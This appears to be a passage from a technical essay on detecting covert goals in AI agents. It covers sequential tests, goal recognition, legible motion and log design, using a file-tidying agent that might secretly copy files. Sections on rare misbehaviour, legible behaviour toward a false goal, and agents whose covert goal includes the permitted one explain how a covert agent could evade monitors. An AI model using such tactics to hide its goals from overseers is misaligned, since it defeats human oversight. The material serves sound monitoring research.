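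Pr(covert | log) / Pr(honest | log) = [Pr(covert) / Pr(honest)] × [Pr(log | covert) / Pr(log | honest)]

If the steps are independent, the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor per step. Each step with the event multiplies the odds by 0.12/0.10 = 1.2, and each step without it multiplies them by 0.88/0.90, or about 0.978. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the average evidence from one step of a covert agent is

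D = 0.12 ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 ln(0.88/0.90) ≈ 0.0021

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the covert behaviour from the honest behaviour, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In general it is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of each outcome under covert and honest behaviour respectively. Statistical definitions of steganography use the same quantity.

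If the overseer fixes the share of covert agents that the test may miss, then by Stein's lemma the lowest achievable false-alarm rate shrinks roughly as e^(−*n*D) after *n* independent steps, where D is the divergence. To bring it down to 1%, the overseer needs *n* ≈ ln(100)/0.0021, or about 2,200 steps. By then an honest agent will have opened about 220 unnecessary files and a covert one about 264.

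The lemma describes the limit as *n* grows, so it gives only an estimate at any particular length, and it doesn't include the chosen miss rate. By a normal approximation, an overseer who counts the events over 2,200 steps and allows 1% false alarms will miss about 23% of covert agents. Getting both error rates down to 1% takes about 5,300 steps.

The number of steps depends heavily on how different the two kinds of behaviour are:

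| Event rate in covert steps (honest rate 10%) | Divergence per step, in nats | Steps for about 1% false alarms, by Stein's lemma |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.00054 | 8,500 |
| 12% | 0.0021 | 2,200 |
| 20% | 0.044 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 9 |

For small differences, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of steps needed to tell the agents apart. The divergence is zero in Log A because both kinds of agent leave the same log, so observing more jobs will not help tell them apart. It is infinite in Log B if a covert agent sometimes copies the files, because an honest agent never produces the entry *c*.

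An overseer can test after every step instead of choosing the number of steps in advance. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) multiplies a running product by the same kind of factor after every task and raises an alarm when the product gets too high. For the file-opening example, the overseer could start at 1 and raise an alarm at 100. By Ville's inequality, an honest agent then has at most a 1% chance of ever setting off the alarm. This holds even if the steps are not independent, as long as an honest agent's chance of the event at each step, given everything before it, is at most 10%. If a covert agent's steps are independent, the alarm takes about 2,200 steps on average to go off.

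*E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test to AI agents. While an agent is still working, the test uses scores for the agent's steps to decide between two hypotheses, a correct final output and an incorrect one, and it controls the rate of false alarms. Such a test is easier to calibrate than one for covert goals, because people can check which outputs from finished runs were correct.

The guarantee depends on the overseer assuming the right rate for honest agents. Suppose honest agents on an unusually messy folder open unnecessary files in 11.5% of their steps, while the overseer assumes 10%. The likelihood ratio then tends to rise for honest agents too. It reaches 100 after about 4,300 steps on average, and the overseer eventually accuses every honest agent working on that folder.

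A separate problem is that steps may not be independent. If a logging fault records every step ten times, 2,200 entries contain only 220 steps' worth of evidence, and an overseer who treats the entries as independent will be far too confident. The same problem is less obvious when an agent decides once how to search a folder and then opens thirty files as a result.

### Base rates and rare misbehaviour

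A 1% false-alarm rate means that 1% of honest agents set off the alarm. The share of alarms that are false can be much higher, because it depends on how many agents are covert to begin with. Take the 2,200-step test, which catches 77% of covert agents, and apply it to 100,000 agents:

| Share of agents that are covert | Covert agents caught | Honest agents accused | Chance that an alarm is right |
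|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7,700 | 900 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 770 | 990 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77 | 999 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

If one agent in 1,000 is covert, an overseer who shuts down every agent that sets off the alarm will be wrong 13 times out of 14. The alarm is still useful for deciding which agents to investigate, since it cuts 100,000 candidates to about 1,100.

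Longer observation can make up for a low base rate. If one agent in 1,000 is covert, the overseer needs a likelihood ratio of about 99,000 to be 99% sure that a particular agent is covert. At 0.0021 nats per step, that takes about 5,500 steps, compared with 2,200 if the two goals were equally likely at the start. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the required likelihood ratio, so making covert agents ten times rarer adds only about 1,100 steps.

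Rare misbehaviour by a single agent takes far more evidence to detect. Suppose a covert agent opens unnecessary files at the 12% rate in only a tenth of its steps, chosen at random, and otherwise behaves honestly. Its overall rate is 10.2%, the divergence falls to about 0.000022 nats, and Stein's lemma gives about 208,000 steps instead of 2,200. The number is so high because most steps are now irrelevant and the overseer doesn't know which ones. An overseer who could pick out the suspicious tenth would again need only about 2,200 of those steps, which would take a log of about 22,000 steps.

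An auditor who tests for many kinds of bad behaviour at once also has to expect false alarms. If an agent has none of 1,000 behaviours, tests with a 1% false-alarm rate will still flag about ten of them. Statisticians deal with this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies this approach to AI audits and notes that related work on adaptive testing has not systematically assessed how reliable its findings are.

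Some rare acts are conclusive evidence the first time they appear in the log. But if an agent copies the files on one job in 1,000, an overseer using Log B, which records the copying, has to watch about 3,000 jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. After 3,000 clean jobs, a copying rate of just under 0.1% is still plausible, and an agent with that rate would make almost a thousand copies over the next million jobs.

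## Goal recognition and legible plans

In the file-opening example, the overseer knew how often honest and covert agents open files they don't need. Nobody has such figures for a new agent, so planning researchers estimate the probabilities by assuming that an agent rarely wastes much effort on the way to its goal. A goal becomes more likely if the observed actions would take little extra effort for an agent pursuing it. Ranking a list of candidate goals in this way is one form of goal recognition.

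### Ranking goals by cost

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, compute two costs for each candidate goal G (which here means a goal, not the system). One, c(G, O), is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G and includes the observed actions O in order. The other, c(G, Ō), is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G without including them in order. The difference determines how probable the observations are for an agent with that goal:

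Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, Ō)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G, O)))

The positive constant β reflects how strongly the agent prefers low-cost plans. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with the overseer's prior beliefs about the goals.

An agent starts at square (0, 0) of a grid and moves up, down, left or right at a cost of 1 per step. Goal A is three squares up, at (0, 3), and goal B is at (3, 3). The overseer initially considers the two goals equally likely, and β is 1.

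Suppose the agent first moves up. A plan for A takes 3 steps with this move and 5 without it, because the agent would have to step aside and come back. So Δ is −2 and the likelihood is 0.88. A plan for B takes 6 steps either way, so Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. The probability that the goal is A rises to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.5), or 64%. The move brings the agent one step closer to both goals, but it is evidence for A because an efficient agent heading for A had to move up, while one heading for B could have gone right.

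If the agent moves right instead, A costs 5 with the move and 3 without it, and the likelihood for A drops to 0.12. The chance of B is then 81%. An agent heading for B can therefore reveal its goal early or late at the same total cost of 6:

| Chance the overseer gives B after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up three, then right three | 36% | 36% | 36% | 81% | 97% | over 99% |
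| Right three, then up three | 81% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

An earlier version of the method, from 2009, accepted a goal only if the observations fitted an optimal plan for it. Ramírez and Geffner show why this was too strict, using the example of an agent that wanders across an 11-by-11 grid to one of six goals. Its path is not optimal for any of them, so the 2009 version would reject all six, including the one the agent reaches. The newer version favours three goals at first and identifies the right one by step 11.

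The formula uses only the best plan of each kind. If an agent has four equally good plans for a goal and only one fits the observations, the formula gives a likelihood of one half, although one quarter would be more natural.

One planning benchmark task was to stack lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the overseer saw a tenth of the actions, the true word was always ranked most likely, but on average six words tied for that rank. Seeing half of the actions reduced this to about two. In an intrusion-detection task with 15 goals, seeing half of the actions was enough to identify the goal every time. The agents in both tasks followed optimal plans, which suits a method that assumes efficiency. Computing exact costs took 20 to 35 minutes for each block problem on the hardware of the time. A faster, greedy planner took under a minute, but it never ranked the true word first when given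 a tenth of the actions.

The same formula applies to the tidying agent. Suppose an honest agent in Log D could also request permission to copy and then not use it, which would waste one step. The likelihood of the request is 0.27 under the honest goal and 1 under the covert goal, because the agent cannot reach the covert goal without asking. So the request multiplies the odds of a covert goal by 3.7. An overseer who considered only which runs are possible could not infer anything from the request, because both kinds of agent might make it. Log A remains uninformative even if the overseer counts wasted steps, because both goals require every action in it.

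### Legible motion

An agent that wants people to understand it can choose its actions with this inference in mind. Dragan and colleagues studied robots that work beside people, and Dragan and Srinivasa define legible motion as motion that lets an observer quickly and confidently infer the correct goal. Their model of the observer compares the cost of reaching a goal by way of the path so far with the cost of going there directly:

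P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(path) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

S is the start, Q is the current position, C is the cost so far, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given point. The bracket is the effort the agent has wasted if G is its goal. The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal G\*:

legibility = ∫ P(G\* | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

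The weight *f*(*t*) gives more credit for early recognition, for example *f*(*t*) = T − *t* for a motion that lasts until T. If we replace the integral with a sum over the six steps on the grid, the route to B that goes right first scores 0.95 and the one that goes up first scores 0.58.

This model differs slightly from Ramírez and Geffner's. After one move up, it gives A and B 50% each because the move wastes no effort for either goal, even though only an agent heading for A had to make it. As a result, an agent heading for A can't make itself legible on this grid. Moving left wastes as much effort for A as for B, and moving right makes B more likely. Dragan and Srinivasa describe a similar limit for the middle goal of several, where the most legible path is the direct one because any exaggeration would suggest a neighbouring goal.

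Their planner starts from the most efficient path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. When a robot reaches for the right-hand one of two objects, the path swings out to the right, away from the other object. Nobody programmed this exaggeration, which animators also use to make a character's purpose clear.

To test whether people interpret motion as the model predicts, the researchers showed videos to 432 people recruited online. Each of three characters reached for one of two objects that stood close together: a simulated dot, a two-armed robot named HERB, and a human whose head was out of the frame so that participants could not use gaze as a cue. Each character was shown taking a direct path and an exaggerated one. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched the video, and rated the match from 1 to 7. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.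 They scored higher for an earlier correct guess and zero for a wrong one.

The exaggerated paths scored 6.75 on average and the direct ones 5.73, against 2.5 for guessing at random times (*p* = 0.019). The direct paths matched expectations better, by 0.8 points. Both effects were small, with the type of path explaining about 2% of the variation. I think this is decent evidence that the more legible path can be the less expected one, but weak evidence that legible motion helps much in practice.

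HERB was an exception, since its direct path did not match expectations better than the exaggerated one. In a follow-up, five people each expected a different path and gave a different reason. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought HERB would grasp the bottle from above.

Exaggeration can also go too far. In the two-object example, the score rises without limit as the path swings wider, because a wider detour is stronger evidence against the other goal. But real observers start to suspect a malfunction, or some goal they haven't considered. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the path can be, and call the permitted range a "trust region". Their experiments in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) found that legibility improved within this region, but that beyond it people became confused and less confident about the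 robot's intent.

### The cost of being legible

Some planners prioritise communication over the task. In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) give the example of a robot that must spell BASH with lettered blocks while an observer wonders whether it will spell BASH or HABS. The best first move for both words is to pick up the H and put it on the table, so that move would not help the observer distinguish them. The robot instead picks up the S and builds ASH on top of the B. It then has to take the blocks apart because this is not the word it needs, but the observer now knows which word it is trying to spell. MacNally and colleagues compare this to an adult who keeps bumping into a closed cupboard so that a toddler will realise the adult wants to put something inside.

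Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* measures the trade-off on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems per domain and four candidate goals per problem. For each problem, the program generated up to 200 different plans for the true goal and picked the one with the best legibility after subtracting a penalty for length. The table compares that plan with the lowest-cost plan when the observer sees every action. The newest work the paper cites is from 2020, so the comparison may miss later methods.

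| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | × 3.08 | × 3.21 | × 1.43 | × 1.17 |
| Blocks | × 2.44 | × 6.24 | × 1.24 | × 2.54 |
| Kitchen | × 1.43 | × 1.26 | × 1.16 | × 1.11 |
| Grid | × 1.03 | × 1.35 | × 1.00 | × 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 |

The legibility figures are ratios of a score based on cross-entropy, so a value of 2 does not mean that the observer is twice as likely to be right. In the blocks domain, without a penalty, the program could improve the score by adding loops, which made plans six times as long. In intrusion detection, it found no plan more legible than the most efficient one. Incomplete logs had effects that would be hard to predict. When the observer missed 80% of the details, the gain fell from 3.08 to 1.15 in logistics but rose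 from 1.00 to 1.16 in intrusion detection.

An organisation that asked its AI agents to act legibly would therefore have to measure how much efficiency they lose on each kind of task. On some tasks, it would also have to change the environment to get any benefit.

### Legible, predictable and explicable

In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) found that researchers were using overlapping words for several kinds of understandable behaviour. They distinguished these kinds by what the observer is unsure about.

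| Property | What the observer already assumes | What the behaviour makes clear |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | a list of possible goals | which goal the agent has |
| Predictability | one goal | which steps will come next |
| Explicability | one goal | nothing new; the plan is what the observer expected |

Predictability in this sense concerns the rest of a plan, whereas in control engineering it concerns whether a fault is inevitable. A plan can have one of the three properties without the others. If two equally short routes lead to a known goal, both are explicable, but the observer can't predict which one the agent will take. An agent can also start with a pointless detour that leaves only one route, which makes its next steps predictable but its plan as a whole inexplicable.

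Explicable behaviour reveals little about the agent's goal. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, showed people the path of an office robot that might be fetching coffee, fetching mail or doing something else. One group saw a path that could still lead to either the coffee or the mail, and the other saw a path that could lead only to the coffee. Average surprise on a seven-point scale was 2.2 in the first group and 1.9 in the second, not a significant difference. The first group was comfortable with the robot's behaviour without knowing its goal. An overseer of the tidying agent could make the same mistake with *r m d*, which anyone would expect and which fits both goals.

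Each property has an adversarial counterpart. An agent can keep several goals plausible, or make a decoy goal look more likely than the real one. Chakraborti and colleagues also describe a stricter standard called security, which requires the planning algorithm to produce the same observations whichever possible goal it receives. Otherwise, someone with access to the algorithm could run it once for each goal and see which run matches the log. An overseer of an AI agent may well be able to do this if the agent's goal comes from an instruction the overseer can change.

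### Counting the goals that remain

An overseer can also use the state estimate to measure legibility by counting goals instead of weighing them. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) describes an observer who knows the agent's possible actions but receives only a symbol for each action taken, and several actions can share a symbol. The observer's "belief" is the state estimate in the case where every action produces a symbol. When the plan ends, the observer counts the candidate goals that hold in at least one state of the final belief. A plan that achieves the true goal is *j*-legible if this count is at most *j*, and *k*-ambiguous if it is at least *k*.

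For example, a robot can build a chair from a seat, a back and legs, or a table from a surface and legs. The observer sees what kind of part the robot is holding, so they can infer that it is building a chair if it starts with the seat, but cannot tell which goal it has if it starts with the legs.

Suppose the tidying agent has two candidate goals, a tidy folder without a copy and a tidy folder with one. With Log A, the final estimate is always {2, 4}, so every plan is 2-ambiguous. With Log B, the final estimate for the covert run is {4}, so that run is 1-legible. With Log E, the covert run is 1-legible if the alert fires and 2-ambiguous if it doesn't.

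These definitions apply to a single plan once it is complete, whereas opacity applies to every log the system can produce. A system that isn't opaque can therefore still contain a 2-ambiguous plan, as in Log E.

Finding a plan of either kind can be extremely hard. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is EXPSPACE-complete. The difficulty comes partly from how compactly planners describe the world. Ten yes-or-no facts describe 1,024 states, and the number of possible beliefs about those states has more than 300 digits. The problem is in the same class whether the agent wants to reveal its goal or hide it, so Zhang's remark that inferring is easy and concealing is hard does not carry over to this kind of planning.

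Counting gives a wasteful explanation the same weight as a sensible one. After the agent on the grid moves right, a counting observer still considers both A and B possible, because the agent could turn back, while the cost formula already gives B a probability of 81%. Counting therefore gives weaker conclusions, but they don't depend on the agent being efficient.

### Agents that don't take the cheapest route

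Cost-based recognition can fail when an agent has habits. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) describe someone who can walk to the grocery by two equally long routes but always takes the one through a park. If this person leaves home in the other direction, a neighbour who knows the habit will conclude that they are going to work, but a method that uses only distance can't distinguish this from a trip to the grocery.

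GRAIL trains one imitation model for each candidate goal on demonstrations of an agent pursuing that goal, then picks the goal whose model best matches the new actions. Inverse reinforcement learning, one of the methods it adapts, also tries to recover the reward behind the behaviour. The evaluation uses F₁ scores, which combine precision and recall, with 1 being perfect. For discrete navigation, it compares GRAIL with a recogniser that learns optimal behaviour by trial and error.

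| Behaviour on a small grid | Share of actions seen | Goals | Recogniser assuming optimal behaviour | Best GRAIL version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual route, equally short | 20–40% | 2 | 0.3–0.5 | 1.00 |
| Pointless turns before every action | 30% | 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Pointless turns before every action | 10% | 6 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Optimal | 10% | 2 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Optimal | 30% | 6 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

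In tests on a simulated robot arm, the recogniser received only the first 2% of each movement. GRAIL improved the score by up to about 0.4 when the movements were noisy. The older approach did better in some cases where the agent behaved optimally and there were few goals.

Seven demonstrations per goal were enough for GRAIL's simplest version on the grid, but for covert goals it is hard to get any. An overseer can watch plenty of honest tidying, but to train the model for the covert goal they would need examples of an agent that tidies while trying to make a secret copy. That agent would also have to be the same kind as the one under suspicion. Elhadad and colleagues connect their work to AI alignment, but they mainly have in mind AI systems that interpret people.

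### Goals missing from the list

GRAIL, like the other methods so far, assumes that the overseer's list includes the true goal. If it doesn't, the probabilities still add up to 100%, so the overseer may become confident in a wrong answer.

Sreedharan and colleagues add one more hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of", which gives every possible behaviour the same small likelihood. On the grid, an agent might reach B after wasting eight steps, on a path that would have wasted 14 steps for A. Under Dragan and Srinivasa's model, the overseer is then over 99% sure of B, however odd the path was. If the unknown hypothesis has a prior of 2% and assigns every path the likelihood of one that wasted four steps, the chance of B falls to 31%, and the unknown goal becomes the best explanation. For an agent that went directly to B via the right-hand side, the chance of B stays above 99%.

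People seem to reason this way. In another experiment with the office robot, which could not move backwards, the researchers told participants that it might be fetching coffee or mail, or might have some other task. They also put a plant and a bin in the picture without mentioning them. One path made the mail impossible to reach, so on the older definition it was excellent evidence for coffee. But it was a strange way to get coffee, and 27 of 30 people said the robot was fetching neither coffee nor mail. When the robot took a more natural path, 28 of 31 correctly said coffee.

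An overseer can use the extra hypothesis to detect that the list is inadequate, but not to identify the missing goal. Even detection fails when the missing goal produces ordinary behaviour. If the list for the tidying agent omits copying, *r m d* in Log A will look like normal tidying and the extra hypothesis will become even less likely.

### When the overseer has a different model

The agent and the overseer may also assign different costs to the same actions. Persiani and Hellström imagine a scout robot searching a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows it on a map. The robot can detect obstacles that the commander's map doesn't show, so a detour around rubble may look to the commander like a move towards another room.

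In their solution, the robot plans with a second-order model as well as its own model, which describes the building as it is. The commander's idea of what the robot is doing is a first-order model, and the robot's estimate of that idea is the second-order model. The robot uses the second-order model to compute how legible its plan is and its own model to compute the plan's cost. In the example, it crosses some obstacles to avoid seeming to head for the wrong room.

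This works only as well as the robot's guess about the commander. The benchmarks did not test that guess on people, because the program simulated the difference between the two models by deleting random parts of the actions. The participants' disagreement about HERB suggests that one model may not fit every observer. Chakraborti and colleagues similarly note that people's expectations vary widely for tasks more complex than moving an arm. If no plan would make sense to the overseer, the agent can explain what it knows that they don't, but the overseer has to trust the explanation.

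### Legible behaviour for a false goal

An agent with a good second-order model can also use it to mislead. Sreedharan and colleagues note that people cannot distinguish behaviour that leads them to a true conclusion from behaviour that leads them to a false one, because both rely on the same inference.

On the grid, suppose the agent wants to reach A but wants the overseer to think it is heading for B. It goes right two squares, up three, and then left two, taking seven steps instead of three. By Ramírez and Geffner's formula, the overseer is 97% sure of B from the second step until the agent is two squares from A. Even when the agent reaches A, the formula gives each goal 50%, because the path was equally wasteful for both.

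These extra steps offer some protection if the agent has limited time or actions, but little if a few wasted steps go unnoticed among thousands. The overseer can also add "A, while pretending to want B" to the list of candidate goals. The move to the right then stops being strong evidence for B, even when an honest agent makes it, so honest agents lose much of the benefit of acting legibly.

Counting the remaining goals is more robust here. If the overseer's model is correct, the final belief always contains the actual state, so an agent that has made a copy can't remove "a tidy folder with a copy" from the list of remaining goals by acting as though it wanted something else. It can only keep other goals on the list too. A plan that achieves a listed covert goal is therefore never 1-legible for an honest goal.

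An agent whose covert goal includes the permitted one doesn't have to fake anything. The tidying agent that also wants a copy does want a tidy folder, so it can sort the files as legibly as possible. The overseer would correctly conclude that it wants to tidy the folder, but wouldn't know whether it also wants a copy.

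## Designing tasks and logs so that goals show early

The recognition methods described so far assume that the task and the log are fixed. An overseer who controls the agent's environment can change both in advance, for example by removing a permission that makes two goals look alike or by logging one more event. Planning researchers call this goal recognition design, and control engineers have studied similar problems since the 1990s.

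### Worst-case distinctiveness

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) starts with an airport whose staff want to know where each passenger is heading. The hall is a five-by-five grid. Passengers enter in the middle of the bottom row and walk to the domestic gate in the top left corner or the international gate in the top right. Each gate is six steps away, four up and two sideways. A passenger can walk straight up for four steps before turning left or right, and staff can't tell which gate the passenger is heading for until the turn.

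Worst-case distinctiveness (WCD) is the longest stretch an agent can act before its goal is revealed. For agents that always take a cheapest plan, it is

WCD = max |π|, over every path π that begins an optimal plan for each of two different goals

In the airport example, a passenger can take at most 4 steps without revealing which gate they are heading for. This maximum depends on the environment, not on any one passenger, so a designer can compute it before anybody walks in.

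Listing every optimal plan would be slow, so Keren and colleagues turn the problem into a single planning task with two imaginary agents, one for each goal. The agents start together, and the planner minimizes their combined number of steps, minus a small discount ε for each step they take together before they split up. With ε = 0.1, the total is 12 if they split up at the airport entrance and 11.6 if they first walk up four steps together. Walking together all the way to one gate would raise it to 15.4, because one agent would then have to cross the hall. The best joint plan therefore has four shared steps, which is the WCD. The discount must be too small to make a detour worthwhile, and any ε below 1/6 is small enough here. With more than two goals, the planner repeats this for each pair and takes the largest result.

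On benchmark problems with grid navigation, this took 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 20.3 seconds for a search through the possible paths.

### Removing one move

The 2014 method reduces the WCD by removing actions, provided that every goal can still be reached in as few steps as before. In the airport, one barrier directly in front of the entrance reduces the WCD from 4 to 0. Passengers can no longer step straight up, so their first step has to be left or right. Both gates are still six steps away, but someone who steps left would need eight steps in total to reach the right-hand gate.

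The simplest way to find such a barrier is to try removing each move, then each pair of moves, and so on. The grid has 80 possible moves, which form 3,160 pairs. A faster search considers only the eight different moves in the two plans that produced the current WCD, since removing any other move would leave both plans available. Removing the first shared move gives the barrier at the entrance, and removing the second would only bring the WCD down to 1.

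With 30 minutes per problem, the faster search reduced the WCD in 47% of problems in one grid domain, 21% in another, 14% in logistics and 9% in block stacking. When it did, the reduction was typically about three steps, or one in block stacking. In most problems it found no improvement, sometimes because it ran out of time.

### Hidden actions and wasted steps

*Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) drops the assumption that the overseer sees everything. An action that fits only one goal reveals nothing if no sensor records it. If part of the airport has no sensors, a passenger can take one unseen step even with the barrier in place, so the WCD is 1. Adding one sensor beside the entrance brings the WCD back to 0.

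They also let the designer attach conditions to an action instead of removing it. In one example, a robot stacks blocks out of sight, and the overseer can hear that it is doing something but not what. The WCD is 3, and a sensor on one block reduces it to 1. If the robot's gripper is also restricted so that it can only open wider during the task, the robot has to lift the blocks in order of width, and its first action reveals the goal.

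The table compares how often each kind of change helped in six benchmark domains, with at most four changes per problem and agents that act optimally.

| Domain | Restricting actions, all actions visible | Adding sensors, some actions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 82% | 84% |
| Block stacking | 61% | 76% |
| Campus | 50% | 79% |
| Depots | 23% | 50% |
| Intrusion detection | 0% | 71% |
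| Spaceship maintenance | 0% | 17% |

In intrusion detection, the domain closest to watching a software agent, restrictions never helped, even when some actions were hidden, but sensors usually did.

Agents that waste steps are harder to deal with. If airport passengers may take up to two unnecessary steps, the WCD rises to 6, and the barrier at the entrance no longer helps. A passenger can step right, go up, step back to the middle and continue up to the top row, which takes six steps and leaves both gates two steps away. It takes three barriers to bring the WCD down to 0. Even a small allowance for wasted steps can have a large effect, as these average WCDs for fully visible agents show:

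| Steps the agent may waste | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 10.1 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Depots | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.5 |

In the depots domain, allowing an agent three extra steps lets it hide its goal for about seven steps longer, because many more plans for different goals then begin the same way.

### Designs tested on people

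Real people don't keep to a fixed allowance. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 200 paid online workers played navigation games on a six-by-six grid. A neural network trained on some of the workers' moves correctly predicted 84% of the other workers' moves, while a model that assumed shortest paths predicted 71%.

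The researchers then redesigned 30 grids, making up to 20 changes to each, and had another 200 workers walk through either the original grids or one of three redesigned sets. Goals were easiest to infer in the grids designed with the learned model of human behaviour, ahead of those designed for optimal walkers. The inference program used the same learned model, which may have favoured those grids. But the ranking was similar when the researchers counted how many moves workers with different goals had in common, which doesn't depend on the model.

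Kasumba and colleagues also replace the slow search with a neural network, trained on simulated examples, that estimates a grid's WCD. The 2014 search took more than an hour per grid on 13-by-13 grids. They compute the WCD from the one path that the behaviour model predicts for each goal, so it describes typical behaviour rather than the worst case and gives a weaker guarantee. They also assume that behaviour doesn't change, which would be risky for an AI agent whose developer updates it every few months.

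### Choosing what to log

In control engineering, the related problem of sensor selection is to find the smallest set of events that an overseer must log for a system to be diagnosable. Yoo and Lafortune (2002) proved in *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems* that this problem is NP-complete, although checking any one set takes only polynomial time. *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010) reports that the problem is PSPACE-complete for models with clocks, as is finding the smallest number of distinct log symbols when several events may share one.

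It is much easier to find a set with no unnecessary events than to find the smallest set. The engineer starts by logging everything, then considers each event in turn and drops it if the system stays diagnosable without it. The result may still be larger than necessary. For example, if one event that is hard to log would do the job of two that are easy to log, dropping the hard one first leaves two events instead of one.

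For the tidying agent, logging only the copy *c* or only the alert *q* is enough to detect a copy. The entries for reading, moving and reporting do not help.

An overseer can also change what is logged as the run proceeds. *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (Cassez and Tripakis, 2010) describes a system in which a fault shows up as *a* followed by *b*. A dynamic observer runs only the sensor for *a* until *a* occurs, then only the sensor for *b*, so it uses half as many sensors at any moment as a fixed observer, which must run both throughout. Similarly, an overseer could keep detailed logs of the tidying agent only between reading and moving, since the agent can't copy anything at other times.

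Cassez and Tripakis use a game to find every dynamic log that works. One player chooses which events to watch, and the other tries to keep a faulty run and a normal run looking the same until the detection deadline has passed. The second player always knows which events the first is watching, so a winning strategy for the first player gives a log that works even if the agent knows exactly when each sensor is on. Finding all such logs can take doubly exponential time, but checking a given one takes polynomial time.

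### Restricting the agent so that faults show

If no practical log makes a system diagnosable, the overseer can restrict the system instead. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath et al., 1998) introduced active diagnosis as a controller design problem, in which a supervisor disables events that could lead to a fault nobody would detect. Another approach is to suspend normal operation and run a separate diagnosis session, as *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) explains.

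A supervisor would help with Log E, whose storage monitor misses some copies. Suppose it misses exactly the copies the agent makes in small pieces. If a permission layer blocks copying in pieces, the agent can still copy files in other ways, but every copy triggers the alert. Log E then behaves like Log C, which is diagnosable.

The least restrictive supervisor is hard to find because two sets of permitted runs can each be enforceable when their combination is not. This happens because a supervisor has to make the same decision after any two runs that look the same to it. *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems* (Hu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem with a condition called normality: if the supervisor permits a run, it must also permit every run of the original system that looks the same. A single least restrictive supervisor then exists. But normality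 also prevents the supervisor from ever blocking an unlogged event, which rules out the fix for Log E unless the log records attempts to copy in pieces.

Hu and colleagues report that active diagnosis is EXPTIME-complete, and so is its counterpart for prediction, in which the supervisor makes every fault predictable. They also give conditions under which local supervisors are enough for a system with several components, so no one has to model the whole system.

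Making a fault foreseeable isn't always an improvement. In Log B, a supervisor could make the copy predictable by blocking the move until the agent has copied the files, but then every agent would have to copy them. A sensible specification has to include what the overseer wants to prevent as well as what they want to know.

### Comparing the four logs

Logs B, C and D can be seen as three redesigns of Log A. Log B adds a sensor for the copy, and Log C adds one for its effects. Log D requires the agent to ask for permission before copying. The comparison below assumes that a covert agent copies the files on its first job, as the optimal plan requires.

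| Log | Longest log that fits both goals | Agent's events before the goal shows | First entry that reveals the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unlimited | unlimited | none |
| B | 1 entry (*r*) | 1 (*r*) | *c*, the copy itself |
| C | 2 entries (*r m*) | 3 (*r c m*) | *q*, 2 events after the copy |
| D | 1 entry (*r*) | 1 (*r*) | *k*, 1 event before the copy |

The second column counts log entries, and the third counts every action the agent takes, as the 2019 version of WCD does. The two columns differ for Log C because the copy is not in the log.

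Logs B and D have the same score, but only Log D gives the overseer a chance to stop the copy. WCD measures how long the goal stays hidden from the start of the run but doesn't account for when the harm occurs. An overseer choosing between designs would also need to know how many events separate the first revealing entry from the harmful act.

Log D works only if honest agents have no reason to ask for permission. If some jobs require a backup that an agent may request and then not make, an honest run can produce the log *r k m d d …*, the same log as the covert run, and the goal can stay hidden forever. Logging *c* as well would limit the shared part to *r k*, but the copy itself would again be the entry that reveals the goal.

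The planning researchers' rule that no goal's cost may rise would exclude Log D, since the request adds a step to the covert plan. An overseer has no reason to keep the covert goal easy to reach and can apply the rule to permitted goals only. But the faster search may then miss the best design. Keren and colleagues' proof that the search is reliable assumes that no goal's cost rises. If one does, previously suboptimal plans may become optimal and create new ambiguity.

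Blocking all copies would prevent the harm, but unless the log recorded failed attempts, an agent that wanted a copy would produce the same log as one that didn't.

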